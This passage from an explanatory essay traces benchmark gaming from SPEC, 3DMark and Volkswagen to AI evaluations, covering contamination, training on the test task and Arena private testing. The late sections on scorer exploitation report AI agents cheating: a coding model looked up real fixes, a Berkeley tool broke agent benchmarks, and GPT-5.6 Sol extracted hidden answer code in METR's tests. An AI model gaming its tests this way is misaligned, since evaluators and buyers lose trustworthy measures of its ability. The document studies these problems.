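A similar case came to light in early 2024, when SPEC added a notice to many of its results for Intel processors. SPEC had ruled that Intel's compiler sped up one program, xalancbmk, which converts documents from one format to another, by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported the change, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* put the number of results at 2,600. The notice appears, for example, on a Dell server's result from SPEC (2022).

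ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared two servers, the one with newer and faster Intel chips using a later compiler without the optimisation. That server won on nine of the ten programs but clearly lost on xalancbmk. Tom's Hardware cites Phoronix's estimate that the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9%. Because the overall score is a geometric mean of the ten programs' results, speeding up one program can raise it that much only if that program runs about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4).

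Some readers of these reports defended Intel, arguing that Xalan is a real program, so a compiler that speeds it up is doing its job. But the word "dataset" in SPEC's notice suggests that the optimisation may depend on the documents in the benchmark. If so, it may do nothing for someone who runs Xalan on their own documents.

SPEC's rules at the time required any method of raising performance to help a class of programs larger than the suite. SPEC admitted in the same rules that it is sometimes hard to separate a legitimate optimisation that happens to help a benchmark from one that helps only the benchmark. The 2026 rules try to do so with explicit tests. They ban the "benchmark special", a method tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that it would not reasonably apply to independently written software. According to SPEC, a method is a special if it does any of these things:

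- it switches on when it detects a benchmark's name or some other identifying feature
- it contains parts of the benchmark's code or data
- it depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark.

A manufacturer can clear a method by showing that it makes at least one independent, real-world program more than 1.75% faster. The manufacturer runs the program ten times with the method and ten times without it, and compares the medians. If the evidence is mixed or inconclusive, SPEC's committee uses its judgement.

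Cache blocking would probably pass the rule because many programs multiply matrices, but Intel's optimisation would probably fail because SPEC found that it used knowledge of the benchmark. The rule is lenient, though, as it could allow a method that doubled the speed of one SPEC program and made one outside program 2% faster. SPEC's larger suites limit how much such a method can raise the score. Doubling the speed of one program raises it by 7% in a suite of ten programs and by 5% in the largest 2026 suite, which has 14.

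The rules also let testers try many compiler settings and keep the best. SPEC limits gaming by publishing two kinds of score. For the "base" score, testers must use one set of optimisations for the whole suite, while for the optional "peak" score they can choose settings for each program. SPEC introduced the baseline rules during the life of the 1992 suite to stop manufacturers from applying "all sorts of esoteric compiler technology". IBM's matrix300 score had relied on special settings for that program and one other.

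The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which publishes tests for database systems, had to make the same distinction in the early 1990s. The Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of exaggerating its results on the TPC-A test. Tech Monitor reports that some manufacturers had raised their ratings by using special switches during testing, such as the "discrete transaction option". The council responded with Clause 0, which was meant to end this practice.

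The TPC also had trouble with prices, because its TPC-C test rates a system's cost as well as its speed. In the early years, manufacturers could simulate the users with a program, but they had to include the price of the terminals that real users would need. According to IT Jungle (2004), manufacturers soon created special low-cost terminals. This made the system look cheaper without improving the database.

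### Graphics cards and phones

A well-documented case of software detecting a test involves 3DMark03, a program that rates graphics cards by how quickly they draw scenes like those in a video game. In May 2003 its publisher, Futuremark, investigated reports of odd images on Nvidia cards. Its *Audit Report* (2003) identified eight places where Nvidia's drivers, the software that controls the cards, detected part of the test and changed how the card handled it.

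In one scene the driver did not draw the sky just beyond the edge of the picture. Nobody could see this in the ordinary test, because the camera always follows the same path. Members of Futuremark's testing programme had a version with a camera they could steer, and when they turned it they saw the sky abruptly cut off. In the same scene the driver replaced the instructions for drawing water with faster ones that produced a similar but not identical picture.

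Futuremark then changed the test's code in trivial ways, for example by swapping two of the locations where it stored numbers. Graphics cards still had to do the same work, so a card whose driver didn't rely on recognising the test should have scored about the same. The score of an Nvidia GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell 19%, from 5,806 points to 4,679. Futuremark's report gives 24.1%, because it divides the loss by the lower score. A card from Nvidia's rival ATI lost 1.9%, mostly in one scene, which suggested that ATI's driver had also recognised part of the test.

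Futuremark accepts driver optimisations as long as the card draws exactly what the program specifies. It had a commercial interest in the dispute, since it sold a test that people had to trust. Hardware companies also helped fund the test through a programme that Nvidia had left. But the altered code is strong evidence whatever Futuremark's motives, because it changed almost nothing except the driver's ability to recognise the test.

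Futuremark released the altered version as a patch, but Weinand reports in *NVIDIA Detonator FX 45.23* that Nvidia's next driver reactivated the optimisations the patch had disabled. The same model of card's score rose from 4,729 to 5,715. Figures posted in an online discussion, *Futuremark Announces Patch for 3DMark03*, suggest that a later patch cut another Nvidia card's score from 6,412 to 5,538. One participant complained that Futuremark then treated the driver as approved because the patch had blocked its cheats. A company that loses only the points it gained by cheating has little reason not to try again.

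Phone makers later used benchmark detection to change the speed of the hardware. A phone normally limits its processor to save power and avoid overheating. In 2013 the technology website AnandTech found that Samsung's Galaxy S4 let its graphics chip run at 532 MHz in certain benchmark apps, which it identified by name, but at no more than 480 MHz in other software. The chip could reach the higher speed, but customers did not get that speed in their games. Similarly, users may not get the special version of an AI model that a developer has sent to a leaderboard.

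Futuremark delisted several Samsung and HTC phones that November, removing them from its rankings instead of just correcting their scores. This did not end the practice. In 2018 UL, which by then owned Futuremark, found that Huawei phones scored up to 47% higher on the public version of 3DMark than on a private copy that the phones could not identify. UL delisted those phones. In 2022 the makers of Geekbench delisted several generations of Samsung's Galaxy S phones because Samsung's software slowed down many ordinary apps but not benchmarks.

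### Cars on rollers and on the road

European regulators used to measure a car's fuel use by running it on rollers in a laboratory for about 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and a fixed pattern of speeds. Manufacturers could legally improve the result in ways that didn't help the buyer. They could choose tyres that rolled easily, start with a fully charged battery and run the test at the warm end of the permitted temperature range.

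The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has compared official fuel consumption figures with fuel records from more than a million European cars. On average, cars from 2001 used about 8% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and cars from 2017 about 39% more. Traffic, hills and impatient drivers can explain some gap, but they can't easily explain why it grew so much while the test stayed the same.

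In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee used fuel records from Dutch drivers to study the gap. They found that gaming increased sharply as European governments tied taxes and limits to the official carbon dioxide ratings. Gaming misled buyers about their fuel costs, but it also saved manufacturers the cost of building more efficient cars, and competition led them to pass on some of that saving in lower prices. In most of their simulations, buyers gained more from the lower prices than they lost by being misled. But the policy was meant to reduce emissions, and the lower prices did not compensate the people harmed by the extra emissions.

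Volkswagen committed fraud to pass emissions tests. Its diesel cars contained software, known as a defeat device, that used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect when a car was being tested. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during tests and turned them down on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University, with funding from the ICCT, used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road. They reported in 2014 that two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted between five and 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company admitted the deception to regulators in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

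Regulators could prosecute Volkswagen under existing law, but they could not punish a manufacturer for picking the best permitted tyres. To stop that, they had to change the test. From 2017 Europe phased in a new laboratory procedure, the WLTP, with a longer and faster drive and stricter rules on how manufacturers prepare the car. Europe also began to require on-road tests with portable instruments. These tests limit nitrogen oxide emissions but not fuel use.

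The new procedure narrowed the fuel gap without closing it. The ICCT estimated that the gap for new German cars rose from about 8% in 2018 to 14% by 2022. The European Commission has better data, because new cars now carry a meter that records their fuel use. In 2024 it published the first large set of readings, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars used about 24% more fuel than their official figures and diesel cars about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids used roughly three and a half times their official figures, largely because their owners drove on electricity far less than the test assumed. The two sources cover different drivers, so the difference between 14% and 24% does not mean that the gap suddenly grew.

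### Disclosure, retirement and measurement in use

SPEC relies mainly on disclosure. Its 2026 rules state that it has no independent auditors for its processor tests and assumes that testers are honest. Testers must describe the machine, the software and all the settings well enough for someone else to reproduce the score. If a company announces a score elsewhere, any SPEC member can request the complete record, which the company must provide within ten working days. SPEC gives the example of a company that claims a high score but turns out to have combined 50 chips. A rival whose machine scored almost as high with 25 may then say so publicly. The rule makes use of competition, because rivals have both the skill to find a fault and a reason to look for it.

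Naming the compiler did not quickly expose Intel's optimisation, because a compiler's name and version don't show how it works. Dell's result, which SPEC published in January 2023, listed the exact compiler version, but SPEC's notice came about a year later. By then, ServeTheHome observed, Intel had already removed the optimisation from its newer compiler. Dell and other server makers had submitted results using a compiler supplied by Intel, so they may not have known about it. SPEC refused further results that used the optimisation but left the old ones in its database, with the notice attached.

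The TPC requires an auditor it has approved to check official results. *Don't Publish Database Benchmark Results* (2021) describes hundreds of rules, and tests that can involve hundreds or thousands of servers. Few companies can afford this, and some publish results without going through the official process. In January 2021 the TPC accused Nvidia of altering one of its benchmarks and announcing scores without submitting them officially. According to BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021), Nvidia had claimed to be 37 times as fast as the previous record holder on one version of the test. Nvidia denied wrongdoing and said it was working with the TPC to submit official results.

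Retiring a test makes tuning to its particular programs less valuable. SPEC has replaced its processor suite six times since 1989, and AI researchers retire benchmarks too. *Fading Into The Sunset* (Reilly, 1996) announced the end of the 1992 suite, and SPEC then stopped selling it and accepting results for it. But SPEC has become slower to replace its suites. The first lasted a little over two years, while the 2006 suite lasted 11 years before SPEC released its successor, and the 2017 suite lasted nearly nine. Intel's tuning for the Xalan program appeared about five years into the life of the 2017 suite. The 2026 suites no longer include Xalan, though SPEC may have dropped it for other reasons. Replacing a test also makes older machines harder to compare with newer ones. SPEC has no formula for converting old scores into new ones, so someone has to test both machines on the same suite.

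Some tuning is useful if the test is good. SPEC (2026) points out that thousands of people use a program called gem5 to design processors, and can test their ideas on the real software in SPEC's suites. A chip designed to run 52 such benchmarks quickly will probably run much other software quickly too. Tuning for Matrix300 brought much less of this benefit, because that benchmark rewarded only one operation. Tuning for laboratory fuel tests brought little of it when manufacturers changed only the tyres and the battery charge for the day of the test.

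Measurement in use is the hardest to game, since a manufacturer can't prepare a car for every journey its owner will make. But owners drive differently, so a car popular with people who drive fast will look worse than an identical one driven gently. Averaging this out takes records from many drivers, which become available only after people have bought the cars. For computers, SPEC itself says the ideal comparison is to run the buyer's own software on the buyer's own work. It says this is often impractical, because the software can be hard to separate from confidential data and few buyers can run it on every machine they are considering.

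## Do AI developers' scores hold up on unseen tests?

Journalists can check a phone's benchmark score by buying the phone and running the test again. This works less well for an AI model, because a model that learned the answers during training will repeat them. Checking its score requires an unseen test, with new or secret questions of the same kind as the benchmark's. Researchers have built several since 2019. Image classifiers that scored higher on the original benchmarks also did better on new pictures, but the results for language models are more mixed.

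### Image classifiers and Kaggle contests

By 2019 researchers had spent almost ten years improving image classifiers on the same two test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten categories). They risked overfitting, or fitting their programs to the quirks of those pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new version of each test set. They took pictures from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet they used only photographs uploaded at about the same time as the old ones.

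Every program scored lower on the new pictures, by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet program fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. That drop is too large to be chance, because the margin of error with 10,000 new pictures was about one point. Either the programs had overfitted or the new pictures were harder.

Recht and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing older and newer programs. The newer ones came out of more rounds of tuning on the old pictures, so overfitting should have cost them the most. In fact the programs with the highest scores tended to lose slightly less. On ImageNet the results lay close to a straight line:

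new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

Programs that scored 70% and 80% on the old photographs would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones, so the better program's lead would grow from 10 points to 11. On CIFAR-10, a 10-point lead would grow to nearly 17. The programs' ranking hardly changed on either test.

The new pictures were probably harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest photographs they had collected, the programs got almost exactly their original scores. A small difference in how people chose photographs had moved the scores by more than ten points, which supports Hardt's advice to rely on a benchmark's rankings rather than its scores.

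The Kaggle study by Roelofs and colleagues used a larger sample of 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 entries. Kaggle randomly divides its test questions into a public and a private part. Entrants answer all the questions without knowing which are which, and see only their public score until the contest ends. A program that has overfitted to the public questions should do worse on the private ones.

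In 34 of these contests, Kaggle scored entries by the percentage of correct answers. The public and private scores agreed closely in all but one, whose organisers confirmed that the public and private questions were not comparable. Two more contests showed a large gap among the top tenth of entries. One had only 90 public questions, and the other took all its questions from recordings of seven people's brains. In the rest, any overfitting usually added less than one percentage point. Gaps too large to be due to chance were more common among the top entries than among first attempts, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it made little practical difference.

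Kaggle's rules may explain part of this good result. Kaggle picks winners by their private scores, so overfitting to the public questions only hurts an entrant's chances. An AI developer doesn't have that reason to avoid overfitting if customers and investors never see a score from a second test.

### New arithmetic problems

Language models can also learn a benchmark's questions from their training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), using GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of the GSM8K benchmark. People wrote all the problems without help from a language model, and the researchers kept them secret.

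After the ImageNet result, the researchers had to show that their new problems were no harder than GSM8K's. They gave people five problems, four old and one new, and asked them to pick out the new one. People chose correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Another group had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, and averaged 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both sets.

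The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Models in the Phi and Mistral families lost points at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, lost little or nothing. Some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard for open models did much worse on the new problems, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that their high GSM8K scores came mainly from gaming the benchmark. Small drops could be due to chance, because a model that solves 80% of the 1,205 new problems has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

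Memorisation seems to explain part of the inflation. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and this tends to be higher for text it saw in training. Models that gave the original GSM8K problems a high probability also tended to lose more points on the new set. This relationship accounted for only about a third of the variation between models, so other causes probably mattered too, such as training on many similar problems.

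The leading models may have done well because their developers removed GSM8K from the training data, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only model in its family that showed no drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for its largest model alone. If they are right, contamination distorts scores most on benchmarks that are still difficult for models, so a clean result on school arithmetic would be little evidence that scores on a harder test are sound.

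A model with an inflated score could still be capable. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model more than 25 times its size.

GSM1k could stay completely secret only until its first use, because testing commercial models meant sending the problems to the developers' servers. The researchers held back some extra problems in case the others leaked. They promised to publish the whole set by June 2025 because they expected school arithmetic to be too easy by then to distinguish new models.

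### Training on the test task

GSM1k can't detect training on the test task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses this term for practices such as mixing exam-style questions into the training data, as the developers of Qwen and several other models did. The term also covers choosing training data by checking which mixture produces the best benchmark scores, as the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider these practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but the practices make models hard to compare.

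They measured the effect by comparing 56 models from before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to report such practices. Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers fitted a formula that takes this into account:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's score and C is the computation used to train it. Below the level c, a model does no better than guessing and scores r. Above c, the score rises with computation at the rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is how much higher newer models score than older ones trained with the same computation.

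Newer models led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to about half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. The extra training improved older models a lot and newer ones only a little, as we would expect if the newer ones had already trained on similar questions.

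To check this explanation, the researchers tried to recreate the lead. They gave some older models the extra training, and those models moved ahead of the older models that didn't get it by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much like the newer models' lead. When the researchers then trained both groups, the difference disappeared again.

Another experiment helped to rule out memorised answers. HellaSwag and a science test called ARC normally score a model by which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead on either test. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, where the model picks from a list of all the options, the newer models had a large lead. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

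Scores still rose with computation after the extra training, and followed the formula more closely than before, so these results don't mean that AI had stopped improving. They cast doubt on the narrower claim that newer developers had found much better ways to use the same amount of computation. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because 600,000 problems may teach an older model some mathematics as well as the format of the test. The same objection applies to Wang and Heckel's results on reasoning models.

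Wang and Heckel have some evidence that equal training does more than hide real differences between models. They ranked a group of models on GSM8K and on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. The two rankings differed in ordinary testing but became much more similar after every model received the same training. If the training had only hidden the differences, there would be no reason to expect the rankings to become more similar.

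They also found that unfamiliarity with a task can make a model look worse than it is. In one benchmark of clinical decisions, models diagnose patients from their history, examination and test results. Models that had not been trained to converse or follow instructions scored poorly at first, but after practice on the task they were about as accurate as human doctors. A hospital that relied on the first score could have rejected a useful model.

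### How many tasks a developer would have to train on

Many leaderboards combine dozens of tasks, which should make them harder to game. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much harder by treating a leaderboard as an election in which each task is a voter. Training a model on one task's test questions amounts to bribing one voter to rank that model first. The paper counts how many voters a developer has to bribe to win.

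The answer depends on how the leaderboard combines results. Suppose it ranks models by their average score on ten tasks, and the leader scores 80% on every task while a rival scores 70%. If training on a task's questions raises the rival's score on that task to 100%, each such task adds three points to its average, and four are enough to overtake the leader.

Now suppose the leaderboard uses the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over the ten tasks. The leader beats 95% of the others on every task and the rival beats 60%. Coming first on a task adds only four points to the rival's average, however large its margin, so the rival must come first on nine tasks to overtake the leader.

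Gordienko and colleagues found the same pattern on real leaderboards. For each model, they calculated how many tasks its developer would need to reach first place. The table shows the median, so the number is at least that high for half the models.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Needed under average score | Needed under mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU on HELM, 22 models | 57 | 16 | 44.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, 4,507 models | 24 | 13 | 22 |

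A model that already ranks near the top will usually need fewer. The calculation assumes that training on one task leaves the model's other scores unchanged, but training on one mathematics subject may well help with another. It also doesn't show how many developers have done this.

Mean win rate, like the average place in the earlier example, can change when weak models join the leaderboard. It also gives little protection against accidental contamination, which can bring a whole benchmark into the training data at once.

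### The coding benchmarks of 2026

SWE-bench Verified shows how several of these problems can affect one benchmark. OpenAI published it in August 2024 after software engineers checked 1,699 tasks from an older set and kept 500. Developers soon reported scores on it for most new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it.

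One reason was that the benchmark often marked correct work as wrong. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. One task's tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

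The 59.4% rate applies only to the tasks that had given a model trouble, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks. If a model could not pass any of them honestly, it could score at most about 84%, even if the other 418 tasks had no flaws. The best published score was already 80.9%.

The other reason was contamination. The tasks come from public software projects, which many developers use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash at length about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini reproduced the fix, including the line numbers, from a task's identification number alone.

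This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible, and that in at least one of them the model's written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. If the model solved all 31 from memory, that added about six points to its score. The evidence also doesn't show that anyone cheated, since the contamination may have been accidental.

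OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where its method had found less contamination. Within eight months, the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on 8 July 2026 according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and did not recommend a replacement. The Decoder describes one task in which the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

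Models seem to have passed many of the broken tasks. Engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, which leaves 482 sound ones. The best model scored 80.3%, or 587 passes, so it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Some of these had tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution, but the engineers gave that as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. In others, the model may have guessed the hidden requirements or seen the original fix, or the engineers may have been too strict in calling the task broken.

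Faulty tasks are common in other benchmarks too. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent found major faults in 25.7% of them, with rates ranging from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety tests. Removing the faulty tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work. It also changed the ranking of models.

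The agent missed 7 of the 21 faults that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had independently decided to fix, and some of its findings were wrong. It may also have mistaken a few difficult tasks for broken ones, and removing those would raise scores even though nothing was wrong with them. But both audits of SWE-bench Verified suggest that the benchmark's faults lowered scores while contamination raised them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a published score is too high or too low.

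### Models that exploit the scorer

In these cases the developer, or its choice of data, inflated the score before the test began. A model working as an agent can also inflate its own score during the test. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids.

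Such cheating can account for much of a published score. The developer of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported that the model scored 81.4% on SWE-bench. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found roughly a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the real fix in the project's history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without looking up the fix.

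Wang, Li and their colleagues, most of them at Berkeley, also built a program that searches benchmarks for weaknesses and applied it to ten popular sets of agent tasks. On nine, it got nearly perfect scores without solving a single task. Some benchmarks let the agent alter the results that the scorer relied on, and others left the answers where an agent could find them. The researchers set out to break the benchmarks, so these scores show that such cheating is possible, not that developers' models usually do it. They also showed that organisers can fix many of the faults. On four benchmarks with sound basic designs, repeated repairs cut the share of tasks open to such attacks from nearly 100% to less than 10%.

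METR ran into the problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks to estimate their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test had more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

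METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

An example shows how the same attempts can produce such different answers. Suppose a model solves nearly all the two-hour tasks, but in ten attempts at 16-hour tasks it solves three, fails two and cheats on five. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds 30% of the time on the 16-hour tasks, so its time horizon is somewhere between two and 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%, and the time horizon is beyond the longest tasks in the test, where any estimate is guesswork. If the cheating attempts are excluded, the rate is 60%, but it is based on only five attempts.

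None of these methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it had to rely partly on the long-term trend and partly on OpenAI's own scores, which an independent test was supposed to check.

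METR was also not fully independent. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

Cheating seems to be much rarer in some other tests. LayerLens' *The Score on the Box* reports that NIST, the American standards agency, found scorer-tampering rates of 0.2% on SWE-bench and 4.8% on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test. LayerLens sells its own evaluations and gives these figures second-hand, so they deserve some caution. METR points out that the rate can also depend on how the tester words the instructions, so comparing rates from different tests is risky.

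Secret test cases help only if they stay secret, as a mistake in Gallego's experiments with graphics programs showed. Three task descriptions revealed the configuration he had reserved for the final check. Some models wrote a special routine for that configuration, and their programs passed the check easily. When Gallego repeated the experiment without the disclosure, all four special routines that depended on it disappeared. One model's program for an encryption task had been more than twice as fast as the original in the final check, but the version it wrote without the hint was about a third slower than the original.

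### Gains that no memorised test explains

The same experiments also produced real improvements. Gallego's tasks used a programming language with few examples of such programs for a model to have learned from. On one task, the models' programs ran between 4.8 and 27 times as fast as the original, even when the final check used a different number system. Another program for that task was 36 times as fast on the cases used during the search, and only the unseen case in the final check showed that it gave wrong answers.

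The mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 are stronger evidence of progress, because a model that had only learned to do well on familiar tests could not have solved them. Some had been open for decades, so no training data could have contained their solutions. Computers checked many of the proofs line by line, which leaves little room for the kind of cheating that METR found, as long as people check that the proved statement is the one mathematicians meant.

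A benchmark score estimates how often a model succeeds on a fixed set of tasks, whereas each of these proofs shows only that a system solved one problem once, perhaps after an enormous number of attempts and with far more computing power than a customer can buy. Developers can also choose which problems to try and announce only the successes. The proofs therefore show that gaming can't be the only reason scores are rising, but a buyer can't use them to judge whether a model that scores 80% on a coding benchmark is better than one that scores 78%.

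## Leaderboards ranked by users' votes

Arena avoids some problems of fixed tests because its users write the questions. A developer can't train a model on the answer to a question that nobody has asked yet, and the model can't tamper with the scorer. But the developer still decides which version to enter, how many versions to try and which one to release, and these choices can distort the ranking even when every vote is genuine.

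### The Llama 4 launch

In April 2025 Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. Maverick appeared in second place on Arena, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the model ranked there was not the one Meta had released. Meta's announcement did say that the rating of 1417 belonged to an "experimental chat version". The programmer Simon Willison missed that phrase when he reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, and he had to add a correction.

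LMArena, the organisation behind the site, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder (2025) noted that the model's replies were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, which suggested that Meta had tuned it to win votes. The released version did much worse, and was in 35th place when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Meta's chief executive about it later that month in *Mark Zuckerberg*.

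The rating of 1417 fairly recorded what users thought of the experimental version, but it misled people who took it as a rating of the model they could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the released version to the ranking and promised to update its policies. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid custom versions, and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name.

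Mark Zuckerberg told Patel that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. He also said that trying too hard to do well on such leaderboards had led Meta astray, because it had not produced the best product or the most usage in Meta's own assistant. He had a motive to play down the leaderboard, since the released version ranked 35th. But Meta could compare leaderboard results with how its own users behaved, which few outsiders can do.

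Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further when he left the company. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he told the Financial Times that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". If so, no single model had all the scores that Meta published. The Decoder reports that LeCun was leaving to found his own company and was generally critical of Meta, so he was not a neutral witness. But his account fits how Meta described the Arena rating in its own announcement.

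### Private tests and users' questions

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions Meta had tried. Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The public records leave out unreleased models, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in the first three months of 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them.

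The researchers found 27 unreleased versions from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. The counts show how much testing the site allowed, but not which company tests most over a longer period, because a model can be wrong about who made it and these months included Meta's preparations for Llama 4.

Private tests also give developers data, because each contest sends a user's question to the developers of both models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. One reason for the gap is that the site showed some models far more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up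 Reka.

To estimate how much this data helps a model, the researchers trained three copies of a small model for the same number of steps, each with a different share of Arena data. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. GPT-4o judged the replies against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice test.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
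|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can overfit to Arena. But practice at answering people's questions would hardly help with a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so the flat MMLU scores don't rule out a real improvement. The model may have become better at conversation. A fairer check would have tested it on questions from a different group of people.

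There is better evidence that the data lets a developer see some of the test questions in advance. Among the questions Cohere received from the site, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Users like to try the same puzzles on new models, such as asking how many r's are in "strawberry".

Retired models cause a different problem. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though the site officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model's rating is therefore based on an older mix of questions, and a model that was good at Korean may rank lower than it would if people could still vote on it. In a small simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final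 order of all four.

### What LMArena disputed

*The Leaderboard Illusion* acknowledges that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. LMArena, which had its own reputation to protect, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It thanked the researchers for some of their suggestions but rejected many of their claims.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many public and private versions as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere had never tested a model privately before these experiments,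 and that it learned only in late 2024 that some competitors were testing several versions at once. Both accounts can be true if the site was open to everyone but only some developers knew what they could ask for. LMArena then promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear.

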